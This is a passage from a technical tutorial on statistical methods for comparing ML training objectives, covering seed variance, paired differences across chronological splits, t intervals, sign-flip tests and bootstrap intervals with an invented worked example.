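A shared starting point may also reduce the spread. All six *MLToolBench* runs began from one checkpoint already trained on examples of tool use, and the seeds changed only the task order and the model's random sampling during the last stage of training. Yu and colleagues say their figures describe only this stage, so repeating the earlier stage too could increase the variation. The 100 trading models, by contrast, started from different random weights. Runs with a shared starting point can still differ, since the three Greek models also shared a starting model and one fell almost eight points behind.

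How much results vary also depends on the metric. A success rate must lie between 0% and 100%, and each of the 250 attempts in the main *MLToolBench* test can change it by only 0.4 points. An investment return has no upper limit, and one very successful stock can dominate it. A bounded score limits variation less when one fault affects many answers at once, as the missing answer lines did in the Greek experiment. *Why2Speak* also used bounded measures, but its results still varied more between runs with one of its two rewards than between the two rewards.

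The *MLToolBench* runs agree more closely than expected. If the 250 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation would be about three points even without training noise, but the observed values are 1.0 and 0.6. Perhaps the model solves most tasks either almost always or almost never, which would reduce the variation. All the models also faced the same tasks with the same evaluation seeds, and three runs can agree by luck.

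None of these studies changed one factor while holding the others fixed, so they do not show how much each factor contributes. There is also no typical figure for seed variance that a researcher could use for a new experiment.

### Repeating one configuration before trusting a gap

In practice, a researcher can run a small pilot, training one configuration several times on one split to see how much the score changes. In the invented experiment, the researcher could train objective B four more times on split 1, where its first run scored 41.

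Everything except the seed should stay the same, including the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test, which can change the results substantially. When Lin and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by validation score, 29 of the 100 models beat buy-and-hold, compared with 18 when they used the final weights.

The researcher should write down the seeds in advance, start each run in a fresh process and keep every result. Discarding a poor run as a technical failure can hide the variation between runs that the pilot is meant to measure. The three Greek runs have a range of 7.7 points, but without the score of 68.7 the range would be 0.2. If a run crashes because of a hardware fault, the researcher can repeat it under a rule that applies equally to good and bad runs.

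Two checks that need little computing help locate the noise. Scoring one trained model several times reveals any randomness in the evaluation. Training twice with the same seed shows whether the process produces exactly the same model. Haridevan and colleagues checked this with hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one weight changes, because two different models can get the same score. The main pilot should still use new seeds, since repeating one seed leaves out the effect of different starting weights.

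Suppose the five runs of objective B score 41, 39, 47, 42 and 41. Their mean is 42, and the squared distances from it are 1, 9, 25, 0 and 1. These add up to 36, and dividing by four gives a variance of 9, so the standard deviation is 3.0. The difference between two single runs has a larger standard deviation, 3.0 × √2 or about 4.2, because both runs vary.

Objective A led B by four points on split 1, 45 to 41. Two runs of B typically differ by about that much, and one of B's repeats scored 47, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

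The pilot's estimate is itself uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 3.0 is compatible with these true values:

| Runs in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Five runs usually expose a serious problem, but they cannot rule one out. They could easily miss an occasional failure like the one in the Greek experiment. If one run in ten fails, five runs will contain no failures 59% of the time.

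The pilot should also use the same metric and kind of period as the final comparison. The five same-seed repeats of the trading model spanned 39 points on the validation measure but 390 on the test, so a pilot on validation data alone would have made the noise look ten times smaller. Researchers can run the pilot on a test split as long as they do not use the results to adjust the objective or pick the best run.

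If the spread is large compared with the gap, single runs are not enough. If it is small, the researcher can next repeat objective A on the same split, because its runs may vary more than B's, and then try another split if the budget allows. Four extra runs add 40% to the compute for the ten-run experiment. That can take less work than investigating differences that are only noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more training sets before they ran their seed test, which then overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

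## Separating seed variance from differences between periods

The five paired differences in the invented experiment range from −1 to +6. This spread combines randomness in training with any real changes in A's advantage between periods. Extra seeds average out only the randomness in training, so how much they help depends on its share of the spread.

### A model of one paired difference

For split *k*, the paired difference is a sum of four parts:

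*dₖ* = δ + *pₖ* + (*aₖ* − *bₖ*) + *eₖ*

The overall advantage, δ, is A's average lead across all periods of this kind and all possible runs. The departure *pₖ* is the amount by which A's true advantage in period *k* differs from δ. The terms *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the training luck of the two arms on that split, and *eₖ* is evaluation noise. Every term except δ averages zero. The observed −1 in split 3 could come from an overall advantage of 3, a departure of −1.5 and a net −2.5 from training luck and evaluation noise, but many other combinations would also give −1.

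The model has no term for how hard a period is, because subtraction removes that effect, which can be very large. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eleven models to rank Tokyo shares, with five seeds each on four chronological splits. In the second test period, 51 of the 55 runs had a negative Sharpe ratio, and in the third, 52 had a positive one. These models learned from labelled examples, not rewards, but a difficult market affects models trained either way.

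Evaluation noise can come from chance in the scoring and from the limited number of test days. The seed variance measured from repeated runs already includes the chance in scoring. Every run on a split faces the same test days, so if those days happen to suit objective A, all of A's runs gain, and the gain behaves like part of *pₖ*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise from randomness in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the randomness in the answers did.

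### The variance of the average

Assigning evaluation noise this way leaves two variances. Suppose the researcher trains each objective *n* times on each of *K* splits, then subtracts one objective's average result from the other's on each split.

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. The constant δ contributes nothing, and *pₖ* contributes the split-by-objective variance. An average of *n* runs has the seed variance divided by *n*, and subtracting one arm's average from the other's adds the two variances, which gives 2 × seed variance / *n*. Averaging over *K* independent splits then divides the total by *K*:

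variance of the average = (split-by-objective variance + 2 × seed variance / *n*) / *K*

More seeds shrink only the second term, while more splits shrink both.

The factor of 2 applies if luck in one arm is unrelated to luck in the other. If the arms are nearly identical, giving both the same seed can make their luck similar, so that much of it cancels in the difference. Two of the models that Chen and colleagues compared contained a small simulated quantum circuit with 18 adjustable parameters, in a network of about 24,000. One model trained those 18 parameters and the other left them at their starting values. With the same seed, the two got almost exactly the same score on every split, so nearly all the training luck cancelled. A shared seed may not help as much when the arms use different learning objectives, because the objective affects how every weight in the network is trained.

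Dividing by *K* also assumes that the effects of the seed are independent across splits and that the periods are independent, which overlapping training windows can undermine. Using one seed for every split may give all the runs the same starting weights, which could help or hurt one arm throughout. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for results that share an arbitrary choice like this. If each of *k* results has variance *V* and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance *V*/*k* + ρ*V*(*k* − 1)/*k*. With five results and a correlation of 0.2, that is 0.36*V*, compared with 0.20*V* if the results were independent. At that correlation, the variance never falls below 0.20*V*, however many results the researcher adds. Using a new seed for each split avoids the problem without adding runs.

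### Dividing a variance of 7

The invented differences are +4, +2, −1, +6 and +4, with a mean of 3. Their squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 16, 9 and 1. These add up to 28, and dividing by four gives a variance of 7.

With one run per arm, this 7 estimates the split-by-objective variance plus twice the seed variance, and the two can't be separated using this table. The whole 7 could come from a seed standard deviation of about 1.9, with A's true advantage the same in every period, or from real changes in that advantage between periods, with no seed variance.

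With one run per period (*n* = 1), the standard error for a claim about periods like these depends only on the sum of the seed and period variances. That sum is 7, so the variance of the average over the five periods is 7/5, or 1.4, and the standard error is 1.2 points. The researcher needs to separate the two variances to make a claim about these five periods alone, or to decide whether extra seeds are worth running.

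Repeated runs on the same split, as in the earlier pilot, provide it, because they share the period and differ only in training luck and any randomness in the scoring. Suppose that such repeats show a seed standard deviation of 1.5 in each arm. The seed variance is then 2.25, and the two arms together contribute 4.5. The remaining 2.5 is the estimate of the split-by-objective variance:

| Source | Variance of one paired difference | Standard deviation |
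|---|---|---|
| Training luck, both arms | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Real change between periods | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 7.0 | 2.6 |

For a claim about only these five periods, only random variation between training runs contributes to the standard error, so the variance of the average is 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the standard error falls to 0.95.

The division also helps to interpret split 3, where A lost by a point, 4 points below the average. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best guess is that the period accounts for 2.5/7 of the shortfall, or about 1.4 points, and luck for the other 2.6. A's true advantage in split 3 would then still be about +1.6 points.

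These figures are rough because there are only five differences. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a measured variance of 7 runs from 2.5 to 58. Even if the researcher knew that training luck contributed exactly 4.5, the split-by-objective variance could be anything from zero to about 53.

### When some splits are noisier than others

A researcher who repeats runs on only one split has to assume that seed noise is the same on the others. In the earlier pilot, five runs of objective B on split 1 had a standard deviation of 3.0, which is a variance of 9. If that variance applied to both arms on every split, seed noise would contribute 2 × 9, or 18, to a total variance of only 7. The estimated split-by-objective variance would then be −11, but a variance can't be negative. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but this doesn't show that the advantage is constant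 across splits.

The calculation needs the average seed variance over all ten combinations of split and objective. Suppose further repeats give an average variance of 1.5 in the other nine. Including the pilot's variance of 9, the overall average is (9 + 9 × 1.5)/10 = 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5. The 4.5 is then still correct, and objective B was much noisier on split 1 than elsewhere. The combinations therefore don't need to be equally noisy, provided the repeats cover all of them.

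Two runs in each combination are enough to estimate seed variance. Half the squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance for that combination, so scores of 45 and 47 give 2²/2, or 2. Each estimate is very imprecise, but the average of ten is usable. Putting all ten extra runs into B on split 1 would describe that combination well but give no information about the other nine.

To check for unequal noise, the researcher can compare the average variance of the two arms, then that of the different splits, and see whether the noisier combinations of arm and split also have higher or lower scores. Success rates near 0% or 100%, for example, have little room to vary. Chen and colleagues found standard deviations between seeds from 0.15 to 1.70 in Sharpe units across their 44 combinations of model and split. Some of this inequality is probably real, because the largest standard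 deviation is about eleven times the smallest. Estimates from five seeds are imprecise, but if all 44 combinations had the same true noise and normally distributed scores, the largest estimate would typically be only five to six times the smallest.

A combination can also show low variance across seeds by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, notes that a small number of seeds can understate the variance, and that the confidence interval does not reveal when this has happened.

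### Crossing seeds with maps

A crossed design tests every level of one factor with every level of another, such as every trained network on every map. It can separate more sources of variation than repeated runs alone. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used one in *Memory or a Clock?* to compare an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, with a smaller network without memory. An agent had to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps on a small grid, and it could see only the part of the grid in front of it.

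The experiment trained each architecture with the same 30 seeds. Each trained network then played 64 test maps once, and repeated the full set three more times with newly sampled actions. In the first round of games, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0% and the other architecture in 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

For one architecture, the model of a single game is

score = overall mean + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + noise

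The seed effect is how much better or worse one trained network is than the average network. The map effect is how easy a map is for all the networks. The seed-by-map effect covers networks that do unusually well or badly on particular maps, and the noise is the variation in results when the same network plays the same map again. This is a random-effects model, which treats the seeds and maps as samples from larger collections.

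To estimate the four variances, Reveron-Fonseca used mean squares. A mean square is the variance of a set of averages, multiplied by the number of scores in each average. For seeds, the calculation averages each network's 64 × 3 = 192 replayed games, takes the variance of the 30 averages and multiplies it by 192. Even if all the networks were equally good, this number would not be zero, because noise and seed-by-map effects also make the averages differ. The seed-by-map mean square estimates how large it would be in that case, so the calculation subtracts it and divides what is left by 192:

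| Variance | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Noise | noise mean square |
| Seed by map | (seed-by-map mean square − noise mean square) / 3 |
| Seed | (seed mean square − seed-by-map mean square) / (64 × 3) |
| Map | (map mean square − seed-by-map mean square) / (30 × 3) |

Subtracting 4.5 from 7 in the invented example follows the same reasoning. In both cases, the variation between groups includes some variation from within them, which the researcher has to remove.

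For the network without memory, the estimated variances were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for seed by map and 0.1313 for noise. Noise is the largest component in a single game, but each network's score is an average over 64 games. All the networks played the same maps, so the map effect does not contribute to differences between their scores. The variance between the scores of different seeds is therefore 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64, or about 0.0055, of which noise makes up 37%. Noise's share was 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the paired gap between the architectures.

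Evaluation noise played a much larger part in another common summary, whether each network "acquired" the task. This required a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive checks during training. Of the 30 LSTM networks, 26 acquired the task, and none of the other networks did. But when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random actions, the result changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM seeds. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this result, though the estimate is uncertain because the interval for the seed variance includes zero. The share was probably this high because each check used only 32 maps, so a network with a true success rate near 75% could easily pass or fail by chance.

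The two measures need very different numbers of seeds. These counts are for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between the architectures with one evaluation per run:

| True gap | Paired seeds for final success | Paired seeds for the yes/no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

Evaluating each run three times would cut the 93 to 46, because most of the verdict's variance is evaluation noise. For final success, it would only cut the 43 to 36. Reporting whether each objective "beat the benchmark" on a split, instead of by how much, risks the same loss of information.

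Using the same seeds for both architectures barely reduced the variability of the difference between their scores. The single-evaluation scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If the two architectures' scores were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the seed counts in the table imply about 11.7.

### Why periods are harder than maps

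Maps in this experiment correspond to periods in a chronological comparison, so the counterpart of split-by-objective variance is how much the true gap between the architectures varies from map to map. To estimate the average gap to within 5 points at 95% confidence, the experiment would need 21 seeds for a claim about its own 64 maps but 178 for a claim about new maps. This implies that the true gap varied between maps with a standard deviation of about 19 points. With five maps instead of 64, that variation alone would give the average gap a standard error of 8.6 points, however many seeds the experiment used.

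Most chronological comparisons have about that many periods and can't easily get more. A computer program generated the maps from random numbers, and it could easily generate another thousand the same way. Periods happen once and in a fixed order, so treating them as random draws from a stable collection is much less realistic for calendar years than for maps.

The designs also differ in what a seed represents. One trained network can play all 64 maps, so it makes sense to ask whether that network is good overall. Walk-forward testing trains new models for each split, so seed 7 on split 1 and seed 7 on split 2 may share little beyond some random numbers.

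In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) retrained an agent that operates websites so that it would stop making particular mistakes. For each of three mistakes, they crossed three separately collected sets of training data with eight seeds. For the hardest mistake, the choice of data set accounted for 48% of the variance in the success rate and the seed for only about 10%. The seed's share understates the effect of randomness in training, because it includes only the effects that a seed number has consistently across data sets. About another third of the variance was residual, explained by neither the data set nor the seed number. In a related test, training twice with identical settings gave success rates of 5% and 86%.

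For chronological splits, it is therefore safer to treat every run as an independent draw within its split. The seed variance in the formula is then the full variance between runs of one objective on one split, regardless of their seed numbers.

Sahu and Pandey also found that their results depended on how they varied the data. When they drew different subsets from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation on the hardest mistake fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the worst failures disappeared. Counting the twelve months of one test year as twelve periods would probably have a similar effect, because the months may share that year's market conditions.

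### Five reward functions, five seeds

Researchers can also cross learning objectives with seeds. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for agents in simulated environments. On each of four tasks, they trained an agent with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds, for 25 runs per task. The table shows how much of the variance each source explained, with 95% intervals in brackets:

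| Task | Reward function | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor (a harder task with a key) | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher (move a robot arm to a target) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper (move forward on one leg) | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey, the choice of reward function explained nearly all the variance between runs. If scores were normally distributed, comparing one run of each of two reward functions would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. This would fall to about 80% if the reward function explained only 66% of the variance, the lower end of the interval. On Hopper, if the estimates are accurate, two runs with different seeds would give the correct ranking only 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

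Some of the language model's reward functions for DoorKey work and others fail almost completely. In a separate DoorKey test with ten reward functions and one seed, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points, close to the largest possible. Two objectives carefully designed by a researcher are likely to differ much less in performance, so the DoorKey result doesn't mean that one run is usually enough to compare two objectives on a task of that kind.

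The intervals are wide because five reward functions and five seeds are small samples. For three of the four tasks, the interval for the reward function's share starts at zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the design. They ran each reward function only once with each seed, so the residual combines interaction, meaning that a reward function suits some seeds better than others, with random variation that would change if the same combination ran again. On KeyCorridor, either could account for most of the 50% in the residual. Running each combination a second time, under conditions that let the random variation change, would separate the two.

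Before the crossed experiment, Wang and colleagues tried a method that needed fewer runs. They varied the seed with one reward function held fixed, then varied the reward function with one seed held fixed. On the robot tasks, this method attributed as much as 440% of the total variance to seeds. The share can exceed 100% because each calculation depends on the one reward function or seed held fixed, which may be unusually noisy. For the same reason, the pilot on split 1 attributed 18 points of variance to training luck when the total was 7.

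## Computing an interval from one run per split

A researcher can estimate A's average advantage across similar periods without separating training luck from real changes between periods. For now, the calculation treats the splits as independent. Dependence between them usually makes the correct interval wider.

### The calculation in order

1. Choose the claim and the confidence level before seeing the results. Here the claim is about A's average advantage over periods like these five, and the level is 95%.
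2. Subtract B's score from A's on each split. This gives +4, +2, −1, +6 and +4.
3. Average the differences, which gives 3.0.
4. Find their standard deviation. The variance is 7, so the standard deviation is √7, or 2.65.
5. Divide by the square root of the number of splits to get the standard error, 2.65/√5 = 1.18.
6. Look up the *t* multiplier for the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Five differences have four, because the mean and any four of them determine the fifth. The multiplier is 2.78.
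7. Add and subtract. The interval is 3.0 ± 2.78 × 1.18, or −0.28 to 6.28.

The data are therefore compatible with any average difference from a very small disadvantage for A to a six-point advantage. The corresponding p-value is 0.064.

A researcher has to choose the confidence level before seeing any interval, because the level can change the conclusion and choosing it afterwards amounts to choosing the conclusion. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) recommends a level of at most 90% for samples of up to 25 machine-learning scores, since higher levels give long intervals. A 90% interval for the invented data runs from 0.48 to 5.52 and excludes zero, unlike the 95% interval. It is shorter only because it misses the true value twice as often.

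### Why the spread already contains the seed noise

An error bar can be computed from one run per arm on each split, even though nobody has measured how much a score changes with a new seed. The five differences come from ten separate training runs, so their spread already includes variation from the seeds.

Let *V* be the combined variance of everything in a paired difference except the overall advantage δ. The average of *K* independent differences then has variance *V*/*K*. The sample variance of the differences, 7 in the example, is an unbiased estimate of *V*, so dividing it by *K* estimates the variance of the average. The interval doesn't depend on how the 7 was divided earlier into 4.5 for training luck and 2.5 for periods. Noisier training would make the differences vary more, which would widen the interval without any change to the method.

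Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove the same result for runs and test items. If each run has its own independent sample of test items, the variance between run scores already includes the noise from the items, so the analysis needs no separate term for it. They also show that when all runs share one test sample, adding runs does not reduce a bias in that sample towards one method, and the spread between runs does not reveal it. Running many seeds on a single chronological split has the same weakness. Five splits with one run each avoid it because each period has its own bias, and these biases show up in the spread.

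The argument holds only if every run uses a new seed. Suppose all five runs of objective A start from the same random weights, and those weights happen to raise A's score by two points on every split. All five differences and their average rise by two points, but the standard deviation is still 2.65. The interval therefore shifts by two points because of the shared weights, and its width doesn't reflect this error.

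The interval is valid under these conditions, but with so few splits it is usually wide.

### A normal interval and an unpaired one

A 95% confidence interval based on the normal approximation uses a multiplier of 1.96. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an interval of this kind for the scores from several seeds. For the five differences, the interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.18, or 0.68 to 5.32, which excludes zero.

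This interval is computed as if 2.65 were the true standard deviation, but it is an estimate from five differences. In some experiments the five differences happen to lie close together, which makes the interval much too short. If the differences are normally distributed, intervals computed this way from five splits cover the true average about 88% of the time instead of 95%.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the pairing. Welch's test does this because it treats A's and B's scores as two separate groups, whose variances may differ. A's five scores have a variance of 138.8 and B's have 98.3, so the standard error of the difference in means is √((138.8 + 98.3)/5), or 6.9. With about 7.8 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from −13 to 19.

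Nearly all of that width comes from differences in difficulty between the periods. The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.98. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) recommends Welch's test for comparing independent runs of two algorithms on one task, where the runs have no natural pairing. In a chronological comparison, the scores are paired by period, and an analysis that ignores the pairing has little chance of detecting a three-point advantage.

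### Counting sign patterns

The *t* interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to check this. The sign-flip test assumes only that their distribution is symmetric. If the two objectives were equivalent, the labels A and B would be arbitrary on every split, and swapping them would turn a difference of +4 into −4. Each of the five differences would then be equally likely to have either sign, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns.

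The observed differences add up to 15. The test counts how many of the 32 patterns give a total at least that far from zero:

- With all five signs positive, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 6 + 4 = 17.
- With only the 1 negative, as in the data, it is 15.
- The mirror images of these two patterns give −17 and −15.

Making the 2 negative instead of the 1 gives only 13, and every other pattern is either even closer to zero or a mirror image of one already considered. So 4 of the 32 patterns are at least as extreme as the data, and the two-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125.

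The smallest p-value this test can produce comes from a clean sweep, in which one objective wins every split. Only that pattern and its mirror image are then extreme enough to count:

| Splits | Sign patterns | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |

With five splits, no result can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are, and with six, one objective has to win on every split to reach it.

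The *t* interval has no such floor. If split 3 had come out at +1 instead of −1, A would have won all five splits. The *t* interval would then run from 0.98 to 5.82, with a p-value of 0.018, while the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.0625. Readers who doubt the bell-curve assumption should discount the extra confidence, because it comes entirely from that assumption.

An experiment by Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, shows how the floor can mislead. Du trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes to the training method, using three paired seeds. A method counted as better only if a bootstrap interval lay above zero and the sign-flip p-value was below 0.05. On a task of sorting news headlines, one change raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20 and Welch's test gave 0.003, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24.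 (The exact minimum is 0.25, and Du's program estimated it from randomly chosen patterns.)

With three seeds, the rule would refuse even a gain of 50 points, so the refusal is not evidence that the small gains were noise. Du presents the refusal as a useful guard against overclaiming, but acknowledges that it results from the small number of seeds. Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the table shows that it needs at least six.

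Assuming that the differences are symmetric is weaker than assuming that they follow a bell curve, but it can also be wrong. If A wins slightly in most periods and loses heavily in a few, its average advantage may be zero even though the differences are asymmetric. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that with a small, fixed number of groups, tests of this kind depend on errors being symmetric around zero.

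Colas and colleagues go further and advise against using any permutation test, the family that includes sign-flipping, with fewer than ten runs. In their simulations with two runs per algorithm, such a test detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30% of the time. A test that counts every rearrangement could not have done that, because four scores divide into two labelled pairs in only six ways and the p-value is never below 2/6. Their program probably handled ties differently. A count that includes the observed pattern, as the 4 out of 32 does, keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size, as long as the symmetry holds.

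### An interval for these five periods only

For the narrower claim that A is better on average over these five periods, the only error is random variation between training runs on the same period. The researcher has to repeat some runs to measure it.

Suppose the researcher trains each objective five times on split 2 and finds a seed variance of 2.25 in each arm, the same as the average used earlier. The standard error is again 0.95. Each arm has four degrees of freedom, for a total of eight, so the multiplier falls to 2.31. The interval is 3.0 ± 2.31 × 0.95, or about 0.8 to 5.2.

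This interval excludes zero and the earlier, wider one includes it, but they don't conflict. The narrower interval supports the claim that A was the better objective, on average, over these five periods. A's lead may be partly due to periods that happened to suit it, and the wider interval allows for the chance that another five would suit it less.

Choosing a claim that leaves out the variation between periods cuts the margin from 3.28 to 2.63. The further drop to 2.19 comes from the smaller multiplier, because ten repeated runs give a better estimate of the noise than five differences do.

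The narrower interval also depends on the variance on split 2 being typical. In the earlier pilot, objective B had a variance of 9 on split 1. If the researcher had repeated both arms on split 1 and found a variance of 9 in each, the interval would have been −1.4 to 7.4, which is wider than the interval for periods in general.

A researcher who cannot run the repeats can still use the interval from −0.28 to 6.28 for the claim about these five periods. If the noise is similar on every split, the interval is wide enough for that narrower claim and usually wider than necessary.

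### Unequal noise and the *t*-test on a few groups

The usual derivation of the *t* interval assumes that every difference has the same variance. Chronological splits may well violate this assumption, since scores can vary far more in a turbulent test year than in a calm one.

Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, show that the ordinary *t*-test survives the violation. They are economists who wanted a way to analyse data with unknown correlations. Their method divides the data into a few groups, estimates the quantity of interest separately in each and runs a *t*-test on the estimates. It relies on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which has these conditions:

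- The group estimates are independent of one another.
- Each follows a bell curve centred on the same true value.
- The significance level is 8.3% or lower, which includes the usual 5%.

The test then rejects a true hypothesis no more often than its stated level, however much the variances differ. A 95% interval therefore covers the true value at least 95% of the time, even with two groups.

An extreme case shows why unequal noise does not produce false alarms. Suppose four of the five differences are 0 and the fifth is +50. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 22.4, so the standard error is also 10 and the average is one standard error from zero. Replacing the 50 with 5 or 5,000 does not change this ratio, because the average and the standard error change in the same proportion. Noise confined to one split can therefore never move the average the required 2.78 standard errors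 from zero.

In their 2008 paper presenting the method, Ibragimov and Müller simulated ten independent groups with unequal noise. At the 5% level, the *t*-test wrongly rejected a true hypothesis in 3.8% to 4.6% of cases. A standard alternative in economics, which estimates one error bar from all the data while allowing for correlation within groups, wrongly rejected it in up to 14.7%.

This protection reduces sensitivity. If A's lead on split 4 had been 30 points instead of 6, its average lead would have risen from 3.0 to 7.8, but the interval would have widened to between −7.8 and 23.4, making the better result weaker evidence that A is better.

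The theorem fits the economists' data better than it fits a comparison of training runs. Their groups usually contain many observations, whose average tends to follow a bell curve. A paired difference averages over many test days but only one training run per arm, so training luck isn't averaged out. The theorem also extends to many symmetric distributions with more extreme values than a bell curve, but not to lopsided ones.

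Sometimes the arms have no periods in common, for instance when the scores for B come from someone else's experiment. Ibragimov and Müller (2016), in *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters*, extended the test to two separate sets of groups. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) sets the multiplier's degrees of freedom at one less than the number of groups in the smaller set. For the invented scores, with their pairing ignored, this method gives an interval from −16 to 22, slightly wider than Welch's.

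### Resampling five numbers

Researchers like the bootstrap, which Zhao and Sha applied to their seeds, because it needs no formula for the distribution. Here it resamples the five differences, and the middle 95% of the resampled averages form the percentile interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend bootstrap methods as the default for most reinforcement-learning comparisons, but warn that these methods need more data than the *t* interval.

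Five differences allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, so all of them can be counted. The percentile interval runs from 0.8 to 4.8, excludes zero, and is about 40% narrower than the *t* interval from the same numbers.

The percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the bootstrap treats the five observed values as the whole population, so the resampled averages vary too little. It understates the variance of a mean by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n* (Knopov and Shvai), which is 0.8 with five values and 0.5 with two. Second, the percentile interval makes no allowance for uncertainty in the estimated spread, whereas the *t* interval does so by using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. If the differences are normally distributed, the two faults together reduce the coverage from 95% to roughly 85%.

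With only three differences, the percentile interval always runs from the smallest to the largest. A resample has a 1/27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the smallest value three times, and the same chance for the largest, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time when there is no true difference and the noise is symmetric. Du used a version that corrects for bias and skew, but it still resamples only three values.

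Published advice differs on how much data the bootstrap needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls percentile intervals too optimistic below about eight units and recommends the *t* interval there if its assumptions are reasonable. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs per algorithm for the bootstrap, because they found very high false-positive rates in smaller samples. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which used scores for outlining structures in medical images, the *t* interval had better coverage than three kinds of bootstrap on all nine metrics at a sample size of ten.

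Knopov and Shvai obtained better results for the bootstrap. When they resampled both runs and test items, coverage was 83.5% with two runs per method and large seed noise, but 94% to 95% with five to eight runs. This improvement depended partly on their setting, because coverage with five runs was only 90% when different runs gave more similar scores to the same items. None of these sources gives a reason to prefer the bootstrap for five paired differences.

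Resampling only the test days, with the ten trained models fixed, would ignore randomness in training. Knopov and Shvai tested the equivalent procedure on simulated classifiers. When seed noise was large, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true difference between training methods about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't improve coverage.

### Runs that collapse

A training run occasionally fails completely, for example because the policy settles early on a useless action and stops exploring. If 10% of runs fail completely, a set of five runs will include no such failure 59% of the time, and the interval computed from that set won't reflect the risk.

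Suppose that objective A has this fault and B does not, that a collapse lowers the score by 40 points, and that A's true advantage when training succeeds is 3.0 points. A's average advantage over all runs is then 3.0 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.0, so B is better on average. An experiment without a collapse could easily produce the invented table, whose interval of −0.28 to 6.28 excludes the true value of −1.0.

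If one run does collapse, the interval becomes too wide to be of much use. If A's run on split 5 had scored 11 instead of 51, the last difference would be −36 and the average −5.0, with an interval from −27 to 17.

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, on a simple navigation task. About 5% of runs ended with very low scores, so a set of ten runs would include none of them about 60% of the time. In one such set, four kinds of interval, including the *t* interval and the percentile bootstrap, lay entirely above the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 gave an accurate average.

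The sample Bernstein interval, a very conservative method, did include the true mean. It requires few assumptions about the distribution, but its intervals are so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

When data are skewed, collecting more of them improves the accuracy of an interval only slowly. Müller (2019), in *Inference for the Mean*, simulated tests at the 5% level with samples of 50. With data from the strongly skewed log-normal distribution, the *t*-test rejected a true hypothesis 10.0% of the time and a symmetric version of the bootstrap did so 7.9% of the time. With data from a symmetric distribution with frequent extreme values, the *t*-test did so 4.5% of the time.

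Pairing helps if both objectives collapse equally often and equally badly. Their difference is then symmetric, with an occasional large value in either direction, and the interval tends to be too wide. The interval can mislead if one objective collapses more often than the other. Five runs per objective can't rule that out, but the training logs may show signs of it, such as runs that nearly failed and then recovered.

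### Intervals and trimmed averages in place of significance tests

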